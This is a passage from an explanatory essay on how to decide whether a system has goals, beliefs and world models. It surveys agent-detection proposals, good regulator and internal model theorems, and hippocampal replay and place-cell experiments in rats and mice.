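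The odds are still informative, because anyone who accepts the same starting assumptions will agree that the triangle running in circles is better described as a device. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because the rule "turn on the heating when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near 20".

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

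In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for stopping the water, but it would behave the same way if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

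Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse has a 70% chance of getting the cheese if it goes right and a 30% chance if it goes left. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If it wants the cheese, it will start going left. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that it slips three times in four. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse will go right.

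These experiments are interventions in the same sense as the ones on Jennie's belief, but the experimenter changes how one thing depends on another, not just what happens on a single occasion. Kenton and colleagues can work out from the results which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

The thermostat fails this test. If we replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep cooling a room that was already cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Similarly, in Dretske's example, the electrician's work explains why the bending strip turns on the furnace.

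This test rules out the rock without a list of goals. But someone still has to decide which variables to include, whether a system's makers are part of it, and what counts as giving it a chance to notice the change. Even Jennie might fail if we secretly moved the bowl and allowed her only one reach.

### Free energy and Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a theory on which physics would settle more than this. His free energy principle is about things that last, such as cells and people, which keep returning to a limited range of states. He argues that each of them has a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates its internal states from everything outside. For example, light from the bowl affects Jennie's brain only through her eyes, and her brain affects the bowl only through her muscles. Once we know the state of the blanket, the internal states tell us nothing more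 about the external ones:

- P(internal and external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket)

Both the internal and the external states still depend on the blanket, so they usually vary together. Friston can therefore match internal states to probabilities for what is outside, and he treats these probabilities as the system's beliefs. He argues that the internal states will change as though they were reducing a quantity called free energy:

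- free energy = surprise + error

Free energy is the sum of surprise and an error. Surprise is high when the system's sensory states are improbable, and the error measures how far its beliefs are from what Bayes' rule would give. Since the error is never negative, a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps surprise low.

McGregor and colleagues observe that researchers who use this principle tend to look for one privileged set of beliefs for each system. Biehl and Virgo add that in this work the system's model comes from its actual surroundings and so can't differ from them. That would rule out the thermostat that wants 22 degrees, because its sensor is in fact accurate. But it also seems to rule out a common kind of mistake that an account of belief has to allow for. Ptolemaic astronomers, for example, had a wrong model of how the planets move. Virgo and colleagues point out that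 the principle also assumes the statistics of the system and its surroundings stay the same over time, which their own account doesn't require.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced Markov blankets to describe which variables in a statistical model someone can ignore when estimating another. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston and his followers have turned this feature of models into a physical boundary between a system and the world, which the mathematics alone doesn't justify. The fact that a scientist can use a blanket to make inferences about a system doesn't show that the system itself makes inferences.

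A system can have a Markov blanket without having beliefs, as a row of dominoes shows. Suppose each domino occasionally fails to knock over the next. If we know whether the third and fifth dominoes fell, we learn nothing more about the fourth by finding out whether the first fell. The third and fifth are therefore a Markov blanket for the fourth, though no one thinks the fourth has beliefs about the first. We could just as well treat the fourth, fifth and sixth as one system, with the third and seventh as its blanket. Friston requires more than a blanket, but we still need an explanation of which systems with blankets have beliefs.

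### Simplicity does not separate goals from errors

Suppose Jennie buys a peach and it rots in the bowl. We would normally say she wanted to eat it and forgot. But we could also say she wanted it to rot and acted efficiently to achieve that. The second explanation may even seem simpler, because it doesn't need to mention her memory.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which says how she turns wants into actions, including her mistakes. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. At least three of them are always available:

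- she always does what is best by her own lights, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does
- she always does what is worst by her own lights, and all she wants is to avoid doing exactly what she does
- she wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule

Stating any of these three bad explanations takes little more than a description of the behaviour. Any explanation, including the correct one, has to determine the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The bad explanations are therefore almost as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct one is probably longer, because it has to specify both what people care about and the various ways they go wrong. Watching Jennie for longer wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes we know what she would do in every situation.

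They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour can't supply them. There may still be a difference between wanting a peach to rot and forgetting about it, because the argument leaves out what happens inside Jennie's head, where a faded memory might show up. But the argument does show that Dennett's pattern in behaviour won't be enough to identify her goals if the only test of a pattern is how briefly we can describe it.

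### Who supplies what is missing

Abel, Barreto and colleagues go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires an independent choice. We have to choose where the boundary lies, because, as the physicist Niels Bohr noted, we can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of her surroundings. We also have to choose what counts as a goal, because we can say that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants to set the temperature to 20. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if we count any change of response as adapting, but not if we count only a change of rule. They call such a set of choices a reference frame, and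 say that a system has agency only relative to one.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and don't yet have a formal definition of a frame. Their evidence also supports a weaker claim than their conclusion. They claim that some systems are agents on one plausible choice of variables and not on another, which could be true even if Jennie is an agent on every plausible choice. And even if agency is always relative to a frame, a system can still definitely be or not be an agent within each frame, just as a train has a definite speed relative to the platform. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain.

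The proposals differ in what they need besides the system itself.

| Proposal | What it needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Biehl and Virgo | A hidden world, a model of it and a reward | The observer |
| McGregor and colleagues | An imagined environment with a chance of success | The observer, with no rule for choosing |
| Orseau and colleagues | Lists of possible goals and devices, with a weight for each | The observer |
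| Kenton and colleagues | A set of variables, and a decision about including the makers | Whoever builds the causal model |
| Friston | A boundary, and stable statistics | The world, if it has such boundaries, or else the modeller |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Assumptions about what counts as a mistake | Whoever interprets the behaviour |

Some of these choices may have a better basis than an observer's preference. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a device's designer, or natural selection, could settle which interpretation is correct. An engineer calibrated the thermostat's sensor and printed "20" on its dial, which is a good reason to say that it wants 20 degrees. These are also physical facts, but about the thermostat's past, so the physical facts might fix what a system believes and wants even if its present workings don't. This fits Dretske's view that what a brain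 state is about depends on what the animal has learned, but it shares that view's difficulty with new thoughts.

This affects what we can learn from interventions. If we turn the thermostat's dial up by one degree, the heating stays on longer. On one description we have changed what it wants, and on the other we have changed what it believes about its sensor. The experiment shows that the position of the dial makes a difference, but not whether a belief or a desire does. We can learn more in Jennie's case because she uses the same belief for many purposes. If she comes to think that her thermometer reads low, she will turn the heating down, and she may also choose a lighter coat and tell her flatmate to buy a new thermometer. If she only starts to want a cooler room, she will only turn the heating down. The clever reinterpretations can still accommodate all of this, but only case by case,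 whereas a single belief about the thermometer explains why the three changes happen together.

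## Must a system that controls its surroundings contain a model of them?

An observer can attribute many different beliefs to a thermostat because she chooses the hidden world and the goal herself. She would have less freedom if a system had to contain a model of its surroundings to control them. The system's success would then be evidence that it contains a model, and its belief-like states would be features of its mechanism as well as a convenient way of describing it.

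This depends on what counts as a model. In the sense that would help here, a world model is an internal state that the system uses to act and whose structure corresponds to that of the surroundings. Researchers often mean much less by the term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and one can view even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a model of the world.

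### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claim to prove that control requires a model. They consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that can respond in various ways, and an outcome that depends on both. Outside disturbances, such as the weather, drive the system's state. They define successful regulation as making the outcome's entropy as low as possible, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this always responds to the same system state in the same way.

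In the table, the weather determines the state of a room, and the entries give its temperature after each response.

| Weather | Heater | Everything off | Fan | Cooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 30° | 20° |

A regulator can make the temperature the same every day only by heating on cold days, cooling on hot days, and either running the fan or leaving everything off on mild days. One that chooses randomly between those two options on mild days does just as well, but Conant and Ashby call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Without the random choice, the regulator's response is a fixed function of the weather.

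The general proof is similar. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. So an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must all lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without changing the outcome.

### How little "model" means in the theorem

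This argument does not require the regulator to contain anything that resembles the weather. Suppose the room is a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees as long as everything is off. The best regulator then does nothing. Since "do nothing" is a fixed function of the weather, it counts as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem for this reason in *General agents contain world models*. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator that only copied its input would count as a model too.

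In the proof, the regulator can also respond directly to the system's state, without having to work out what that state is. A thermostat has to rely on a sensor. Conant and Ashby knew that regulators differ in this way, and gave the example of a cow. Its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. In a blast of icy air, its skin detects the cold, and the cow's temperature rises without falling first. They thought correcting errors after they occur was inferior, because some error always remains.

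Wentworth shows that the regulator need not observe the system's full state if we judge regulators by how good their outcomes are. The simplest optimal regulator's response is then a deterministic function of the probability of each state given its evidence. He wasn't sure whether this also held for regulators that minimise entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* offers a proof for that case.

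Predictable outcomes need not be good ones. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose cleaners can't always keep the streets clear. If they stayed at home, the streets would always be full of rubbish, which would minimise the entropy of the outcome. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby never equated low entropy with a good result, and that "good regulator" only means one that keeps things regular. This reply defends the theorem, but not the grand conclusion about brains that Conant and Ashby drew from it.

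### Storing information for a task that comes later

Wentworth's main repair concerns memory. Suppose Jennie looks around her kitchen in the morning and goes shopping in the evening. If she only ever has to decide whether to buy a peach, she needs to remember only whether there is one in the bowl. But if her flatmate may call and ask her to buy the ingredients for any of a hundred recipes, she has to remember everything in the kitchen that could matter to any of them.

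In his set-up, a regulator receives some information, stores something, and later receives more information that determines which task it faces. He proves that what it stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities that the earlier information gives to each state of the system, if four conditions hold:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions
- it has to keep the earlier information until it acts
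- it stores as little as it can without making worse decisions
- the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would change the best action in at least one of them

For example, suppose Jennie only glimpsed the bowl and might later be offered a bet that is worth taking only if she is more than 75% sure it holds a peach. To accept the bet when she is 80% sure and refuse it when she is 70% sure, she needs a different memory in each case.

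This is a much better result than the original because it is about a state inside the regulator. The earlier information can affect the later action only through that state, so the regulator does use the state. But real animals don't make perfect decisions or store the bare minimum. Jennie probably remembers the colour of the bowl too. The stored state could also be a single number that labels a whole arrangement of the kitchen, with no separate part for the peach, so the theorem doesn't support Fodor's claim that beliefs have parts. Wentworth said in the discussion that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of what it models, which this theorem doesn't address.

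### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a separate result called the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain something that can generate disturbances of that kind.

Suppose a steady draught cools a room by 4 degrees. Each minute, a proportional controller sets the heating to half the current shortfall, which is how far the room is below its target temperature, while an integral controller adds half the shortfall to the heating it is providing. The table gives the heating and the shortfall in degrees.

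| Minute | Proportional: heating | Proportional: shortfall | Integral: heating | Integral: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Eventually | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | 0 |

The proportional controller never gets rid of the shortfall, because without a shortfall it would provide no heating. The integral controller ends up storing the number 4, which matches the draught. It then needs no further correction, since neither the draught nor the stored number changes.

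If the sun warmed the room every day and left it to cool every night, a stored constant would always lag behind. To cancel a regular cycle completely, the controller needs an oscillator with the same period, and has to adjust the oscillator's strength and timing until no error is left. The oscillator then stays in step with the sun without further correction.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* defines a model as a coarse-graining that matches each state of the thing modelled to a state of the controller, where the match continues to hold as both change. For example, a dial with 24 positions that moves on by one every hour can model the sun's daily cycle, because if its position matches the sun's now, it will still match an hour later. The matching is part of the designer's description, though it can identify a real part of the controller, such as a stored number.

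The principle needs strong assumptions. The controller must reach its target from any starting point and stay there. Once there, it must run without responding to what it controls. Many good controllers do keep responding, because in noisy surroundings they must keep making corrections to stay within a margin of error. To show that the controller models the disturbance, rather than only the whole system of disturbance, room and controller, engineers also assume that each state of the disturbance eventually occurs with exactly one state of the room and controller. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, this last assumption is hard to justify.

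### How bacteria use integral feedback

Biologists have used the principle to study how organisms, including bacteria, adapt. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, occasionally tumbling and setting off in a random direction. When it meets more of a chemical that attracts it, it tumbles less often, so it tends to keep swimming toward higher concentrations. If the concentration then stays at the new level, the bacterium soon goes back to tumbling almost exactly as often as before, so it can respond to another rise.

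The bacterium does this by changing its receptors. In the standard simplified account, one enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors at a steady rate, while another removes them only from active receptors. The number of tags keeps changing until the receptors' activity returns to normal, just as the integral controller's heating keeps changing until the shortfall is zero.

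The number of tags comes to correspond to the concentration outside and affects how the bacterium swims, so it is a very small world model. But it tracks one quantity for one purpose, and the bacterium can't use it to work out anything else. Jennie's belief about the peach, by contrast, affects what she eats, buys and tells her guests.

### A model that the observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model, even if it sees only part of its surroundings or regulates only its own internal state. They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing is random. An observer chooses which combinations of the system's state and the state of its surroundings are acceptable. The system is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable combinations that the system and its surroundings never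 leave once they are in it.

To find out what the system believes in a given state, the observer lists the states of the surroundings paired with that state in the closed set. These are the states of the surroundings that the system considers possible. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs always change sensibly as new readings come in, if we allow the system to forget things.

For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. After each minute, a thermostat switches the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. We want the room to stay between 18 and 21 degrees. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the room will alternate between 19 and 20 forever. The theorem therefore allows an observer to say that the thermostat is certain the room is at 19 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 when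 it is off. It also allows the observer to choose a larger closed set, in which the heater is on at 18 or 19 degrees and off at 20 or 21, and to say that the thermostat believes only that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its supposed beliefs about the door therefore never change, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change as she finds clues and rules out suspects. Many simple robots fall in between. In one design by Valentino Braitenberg, two light sensors each drive the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot turns towards a lamp. The theorem covers such robots because it allows a model to be trivial or nearly so, although people often cite them as counterexamples to the idea that control needs a model.

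As with the coin counter, the beliefs needn't be about the system's real surroundings. If the thermostat would also keep a fish tank at the right temperature, an observer can interpret it as having a model of the tank. The theorem therefore redescribes good regulation in terms of beliefs and adds nothing about how the system works. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the system, though they think the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

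### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. They assume that:

- the surroundings have finitely many states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change
- the agent always knows which state it is in, and never acts at random
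- for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance

They prove that anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can work out the probabilities that govern its surroundings.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we could tell the mouse on the icy floor, which slips a quarter of the time, to try to go right 20 times. Before it starts, it must press one lever to aim for at most r slips or another to aim for more than r. It has a 41% chance of slipping at most four times and a 62% chance of slipping at most five times. So if it is good at achieving goals, it will choose "more than" when r is 4 and "at most" when r is 5. From these choices, someone who knew nothing about the ice could infer that the mouse slips roughly five times in 20.

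If p is the true probability and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success, then

- error in the recovered probability ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of one quarter and an agent that always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points if n is 101, and 2 points if n is 1,001. For rare events, even a small error can be large compared with the probability itself. Agents that care only about the next step needn't have learned any of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer how likely any particular change is from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

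They also tested the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

This method avoids the problem of distinguishing the thermostat's goals from its beliefs, because the experimenter gives the agent its goals. But these goals are strange, since by choosing a lever the mouse more or less answers a question about how slippery the floor is. An animal could be versatile in ordinary life and still be bad at such questions.

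*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their surroundings, as long as they achieve more than half of the best possible success. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals would always achieve at least half, and its choices would reveal nothing. In the extended proof, the agent can choose a goal and then move at random, because there is no time limit, and it may succeed without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

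### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table like Block's shows the difference. Suppose it lists the best action for every goal after every possible history. We could work out how often the mouse slips by watching the table's choices between levers, but the table has no entry for that probability, and no step in its operation uses it. Whoever compiled the table may have used a model or may have found the entries by trial and error.

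The theorem establishes that the information is there, but a world model in the fuller sense must also affect what the system does. To test for that, an experimenter has to change the supposed model and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Researchers already do this with artificial neural networks that play board games. They alter the internal activity that seems to represent the board and check whether the network chooses moves as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues worry that using this test to show that an agent has a model may be circular, because it assumes that the agent will adapt sensibly to the change. But the test at least shows whether the altered state affects what the network does, which we can't learn from its policy alone.

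### Using the world instead of a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. In his view, a robot that keeps looking where it is going doesn't need an internal map, and all intelligent behaviour can come from such loops of perception and action. Richens and colleagues think the success of systems built without explicit models has largely supported him, though they also cite growing evidence that such systems learn implicit models.

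The psychologist James Gibson similarly thought that the changing pattern of light reaching a moving animal contains enough information to guide it, so the animal doesn't have to construct an inner picture of its surroundings. A fielder can catch a high ball this way, for example. If the ball's image speeds up as it rises, the ball will go over her head, and if the image slows down, the ball will land in front of her. By running so that the image rises at a steady speed, she arrives where the ball comes down without calculating where that will be.

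None of the theorems rules this out. The fielder has one task, and she keeps getting the information she needs as she runs. Wentworth's theorem is about information that a system must store for later, and Richens and colleagues' theorem is about agents that can achieve many different goals. Jennie, too, can reach for a bowl in front of her by watching her hand and correcting its course.

When she is at the office, wondering whether to buy peaches on the way home, she can't look in the bowl. She could ring her flatmate or check a list on her phone, and Brooks could fairly say that she was still relying on the world rather than on memory. But if she does neither and still, week after week, buys peaches only when the bowl is empty, then something in her must vary with what was in the bowl and affect what she buys.

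## Do imagined futures in animal brains cause what the animal does?

At the office, Jennie may picture herself coming home that evening to an empty fruit bowl, and so buy peaches on the way. A future event can't act on the present, but the present state of her brain, which represents that evening, can. If her flatmate has already filled the bowl, the evening she pictured will never happen, but she will still buy the peaches.

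Determinism doesn't make this harder to understand. Jennie can picture one evening with peaches and one without, even if the state of the world already determines which she will have. Similarly, a map can show two roads to a driver who is bound to take the first.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that organisms carry in their heads a small-scale model of reality, including their own possible actions, so they can try out an action in the model and avoid it if it turns out badly. By a model he meant a physical system that works in the same way as the thing it models, in the respects that matter. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea but whose movements follow the pattern of the tides. An operator could use it to work out a year's tides in a few hours. An integral controller can't work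 out future events in this way.

The theorems about control and models don't show whether an animal uses such a model, so researchers have to examine its brain. They need to find a brain state that represents somewhere the animal isn't, and then test whether that state affects what the animal does. Most of this research concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for remembering places and events.

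### Reading a location from a rat's neurons

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire mostly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. One might fire near the door of a box and another in the far corner. Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, explains that where a cell fires in one environment doesn't predict where it fires in another. A cell therefore stands for a place only as part of a particular map.

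Researchers first record many place cells while the rat runs around, and work out how often each one fires in each place. They can then infer a place from the firing. If they treat every place as equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule says that

- P(place | spikes) is proportional to P(spikes | place)

A spike is a single firing of a neuron. Suppose one neuron fires on average eight times a second when an animal is in the left arm of a maze and once a second when it is in the right arm, and another does the reverse. If they fire independently and at random around those averages, each spike from the first neuron multiplies the odds on the left arm by eight, and each spike from the second divides them by eight. Two spikes from the first neuron and none from the second make the odds 64 to 1 in favour of the left arm.

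While a rat is running, the decoded place is usually close to the rat's actual location. At other times the two differ, which might be an error. Johnson argues that we can often tell errors from memories by checking whether the cells fire in a pattern that fits a single place. If the rat is recalling another part of the maze, the cells for that part should fire together while the others stay quiet, whereas noise would activate a combination of cells that doesn't fit any place. In one of his examples, a rat sat at a feeder while the decoded location moved through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds, about 50 times faster than the rat could run it.

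*Imagination* may be too strong a word for this. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* uses the word for hippocampal representations of alternatives to an animal's actual experience, whether past, present or future. Decoding can show that the cells represent another place, but not that the rat experiences anything like a mental picture.

### Looking down both arms of a maze

Rats sometimes pause where a maze divides and look back and forth. Researchers in the 1930s named this behaviour "vicarious trial and error", implying that the rat was thinking about the future (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*).

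Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from the CA3 region of the hippocampus while rats made decisions of this kind. The location decoded from the neural activity swept forward down one path and then down the other. In his thesis, Johnson describes six rats on a maze with four T-shaped choices in a row, and two on a maze with a single choice, where a tone signaled which side would have food. The sweeps tended to occur when the rats looked back and forth, and depended on the task and how much experience the rats had with it.

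We would expect the sweeps if rats try out paths as Craik proposed, but later research makes this less certain. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that cells alternated between representing two upcoming paths at a steady eight cycles a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the switching grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point, but didn't seem to control directly which path they took.

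In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025), Vollan and colleagues found that the location decoded from a rat's brain activity sweeps alternately to its left and right, even when the rat has no decision to make. Some sweeps went into places the rat had never visited and couldn't reach. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the sweeps sample the surroundings, much as a person might glance from side to side while walking. If so, alternation alone is poor evidence that a rat is comparing its options.

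### Does replay show where the rat will go next?

When a rat stops to eat or rest, its hippocampus produces short bursts of activity called ripples. During many ripples, place cells fire in the order they would if the rat were moving along a route. Researchers call this replay, though the rat may never have taken that route.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) had four rats look for liquid chocolate in a square arena two metres wide with 36 wells. Each rat first had to find a reward at an unpredictable well, and could then get another at a "home" well, which changed only between days. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 hippocampal cells at once and found 2,028 place cell sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average.

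Sequences that began when the rat was away from home ended there more often than anywhere else. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This held even in the first 19 trials of each day, when the rat never went home from the same well twice, so it can't simply have been replaying an earlier trip. The rats also weren't usually facing the way they were about to go. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes an earlier supporting result by Singer and colleagues. Once their rats had learned a maze with two choices, replay just before the choice was more likely to depict the correct path than the incorrect one.

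But home was both a place where the rats had often found food and the place they were about to go. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) separated these two possibilities in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*. Their four rats chose between eight maze arms, only one of which had food at any time. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards from that arm, the food moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it.

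While the rats were searching, about 20% of their replays of the arms before each choice were of the arm that used to have the food, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. They went on replaying it long after they had stopped going there. Replay of the arm they were about to choose was only slightly more common than chance, and not in every rat. It was at least as common before mistakes as before correct choices, and in two rats it was more common. A statistical model that used the number of replays to tell correct choices from mistakes did little or no better than guessing. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay preserves memories of rewarding or long-unvisited places and doesn't guide the next choice.

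They also found that rats replayed the current goal consistently more than other arms only after finding food there at least five times. This could explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's rats so often replayed the way home, but not why the sequences still matched the rats' next path, and represented home less, when the rats were about to go somewhere else. The results may differ because a rat crossing an open arena from a new starting point has to work out a route, while a rat in an eight-arm maze only has to remember which arm to enter.

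Rats that could receive shocks replayed paths mostly at the main feeder between trials, according to *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*. One of the four rats twice replayed a path up an arm with shocks and then one up the safe arm. This happened on trials where the experimenters had left the rat no choice, even though the sequence looks like deliberation.

Replay may have both functions. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, found support for each. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result of their choice, people replayed paths more if they had visited them less in the recent past. *Prefrontal–thalamic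 goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off differ depending on where it is going.

### Stopping the ripples

Even if replay perfectly predicted a rat's choices, it might not affect them. The rat could have already decided, and that decision could be causing both the replay and the movement.

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues tested this in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (2012) by interrupting ripples in six rats over eight days. The rats got food for visiting the arms of a W-shaped track in the order centre, left, centre, right. From an outer arm, a rat always had to return to the centre. From the centre, it had to remember which outer arm it had last visited and go to the other one. Whenever a computer detected a ripple, it triggered an electrical pulse that ended the ripple within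 25 milliseconds. Four more rats received the pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds late, which left the ripple intact, and another four received no pulse.

Each of the six rats with interrupted ripples learned the choice from the centre more slowly than any of the other eight. If the interruptions had made no difference, they would have been the slowest six in only about one in 3,000 experiments. These six rats learned to return to the centre as well as the others did, and their place cells still fired in the usual places, so the pulses had not disrupted their memory or sense of place in general.

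This is good evidence that ripples help rats use recent memories on this task, but other animals seem to manage without them. In some other memory tasks, rats have remembered locations normally despite the same kind of interruption. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal when the hippocampus isn't working. The hippocampus may still have an effect when it is working, since another part of the brain may take over only when it isn't, like the second child who throws a stone only if the first does not.

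Jadhav and colleagues also interrupted ripples regardless of which path the ripples depicted, so their experiment shows that ripples mattered, but not that their content did. To test whether content matters, an experimenter has to replace one content with another.

### Changing what the neurons represent

In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez and colleagues let mice explore a harmless box and labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active there, so that light would later make them fire. They then put the mice in a second box and gave them electric shocks while using light to reactivate the neurons labelled in the first. When the mice returned to the first box they froze, a sign of fear, although they had never been shocked there. They didn't freeze like this in a third box.

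In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson and colleagues (2020) changed what a mouse's neurons represented at the moment it acted. Mice ran along a virtual track and learned to lick for a reward at one location. The experimenters found individual place cells for that location and used light to activate a few of them when the mouse was elsewhere on the track. The mice then licked more at the wrong location, as if they had reached the reward.

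In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, Lai and colleagues (2023) read rats' neural activity rather than stimulating it. A computer decoded a place from each rat's hippocampus and moved the rat, or an object, towards that place in a virtual arena. The rats learned to reach goals by producing the right activity, and could keep an object at a goal for several seconds. So rats can activate the representation of a distant place when it is useful to them, and sustain it for much longer than a replay lasts.

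The computer in this experiment fits Dretske's account of how content can be a cause. It responded only to neural activity, but Lai and colleagues had calibrated it using what that activity indicated when the rats moved around the arena. So what the cells indicated earlier explains why a certain pattern moved the rat to one place and not another.

Robinson and colleagues' result has a simpler explanation. During training, the cells for the reward place may have become linked directly to licking, so that activating them made the mouse lick even though they represented nothing. Making the reward unpleasant before activating the cells would test this. The mouse should still lick if the cells simply trigger licking, but not if they represent where the mouse is, because it would no longer want what is there. Psychologists already use this kind of test to tell goal-directed actions from habits.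 Johnson cites experiments in which animals responded to such a change in the reward only early in training.

### How the four views read the same result

If the mice passed this test, then unlike in the monkey recordings, the experimenters would have changed a state that represents something, and the behaviour would have changed as we would predict from what that state represents. The table gives each view's explanation of the extra licking and a finding that would count against it.

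| View | Why the mouse licked | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Inner structures | A state representing the reward place combined with the mouse's want | Activating the cells changes licking but nothing else that depends on being at that place |
| Real patterns | The mouse behaved like one that believed it was at the reward, which is the easiest way to predict it | The mouse does a mixture of things that no belief would predict |
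| Exclusion | The neurons caused it, and the representation did too only if it is a neural state | Behaviour changes without any change in its physical causes |
| Difference-making | It represented the reward place, whichever cells were involved | Other cells for the same place have a different effect |

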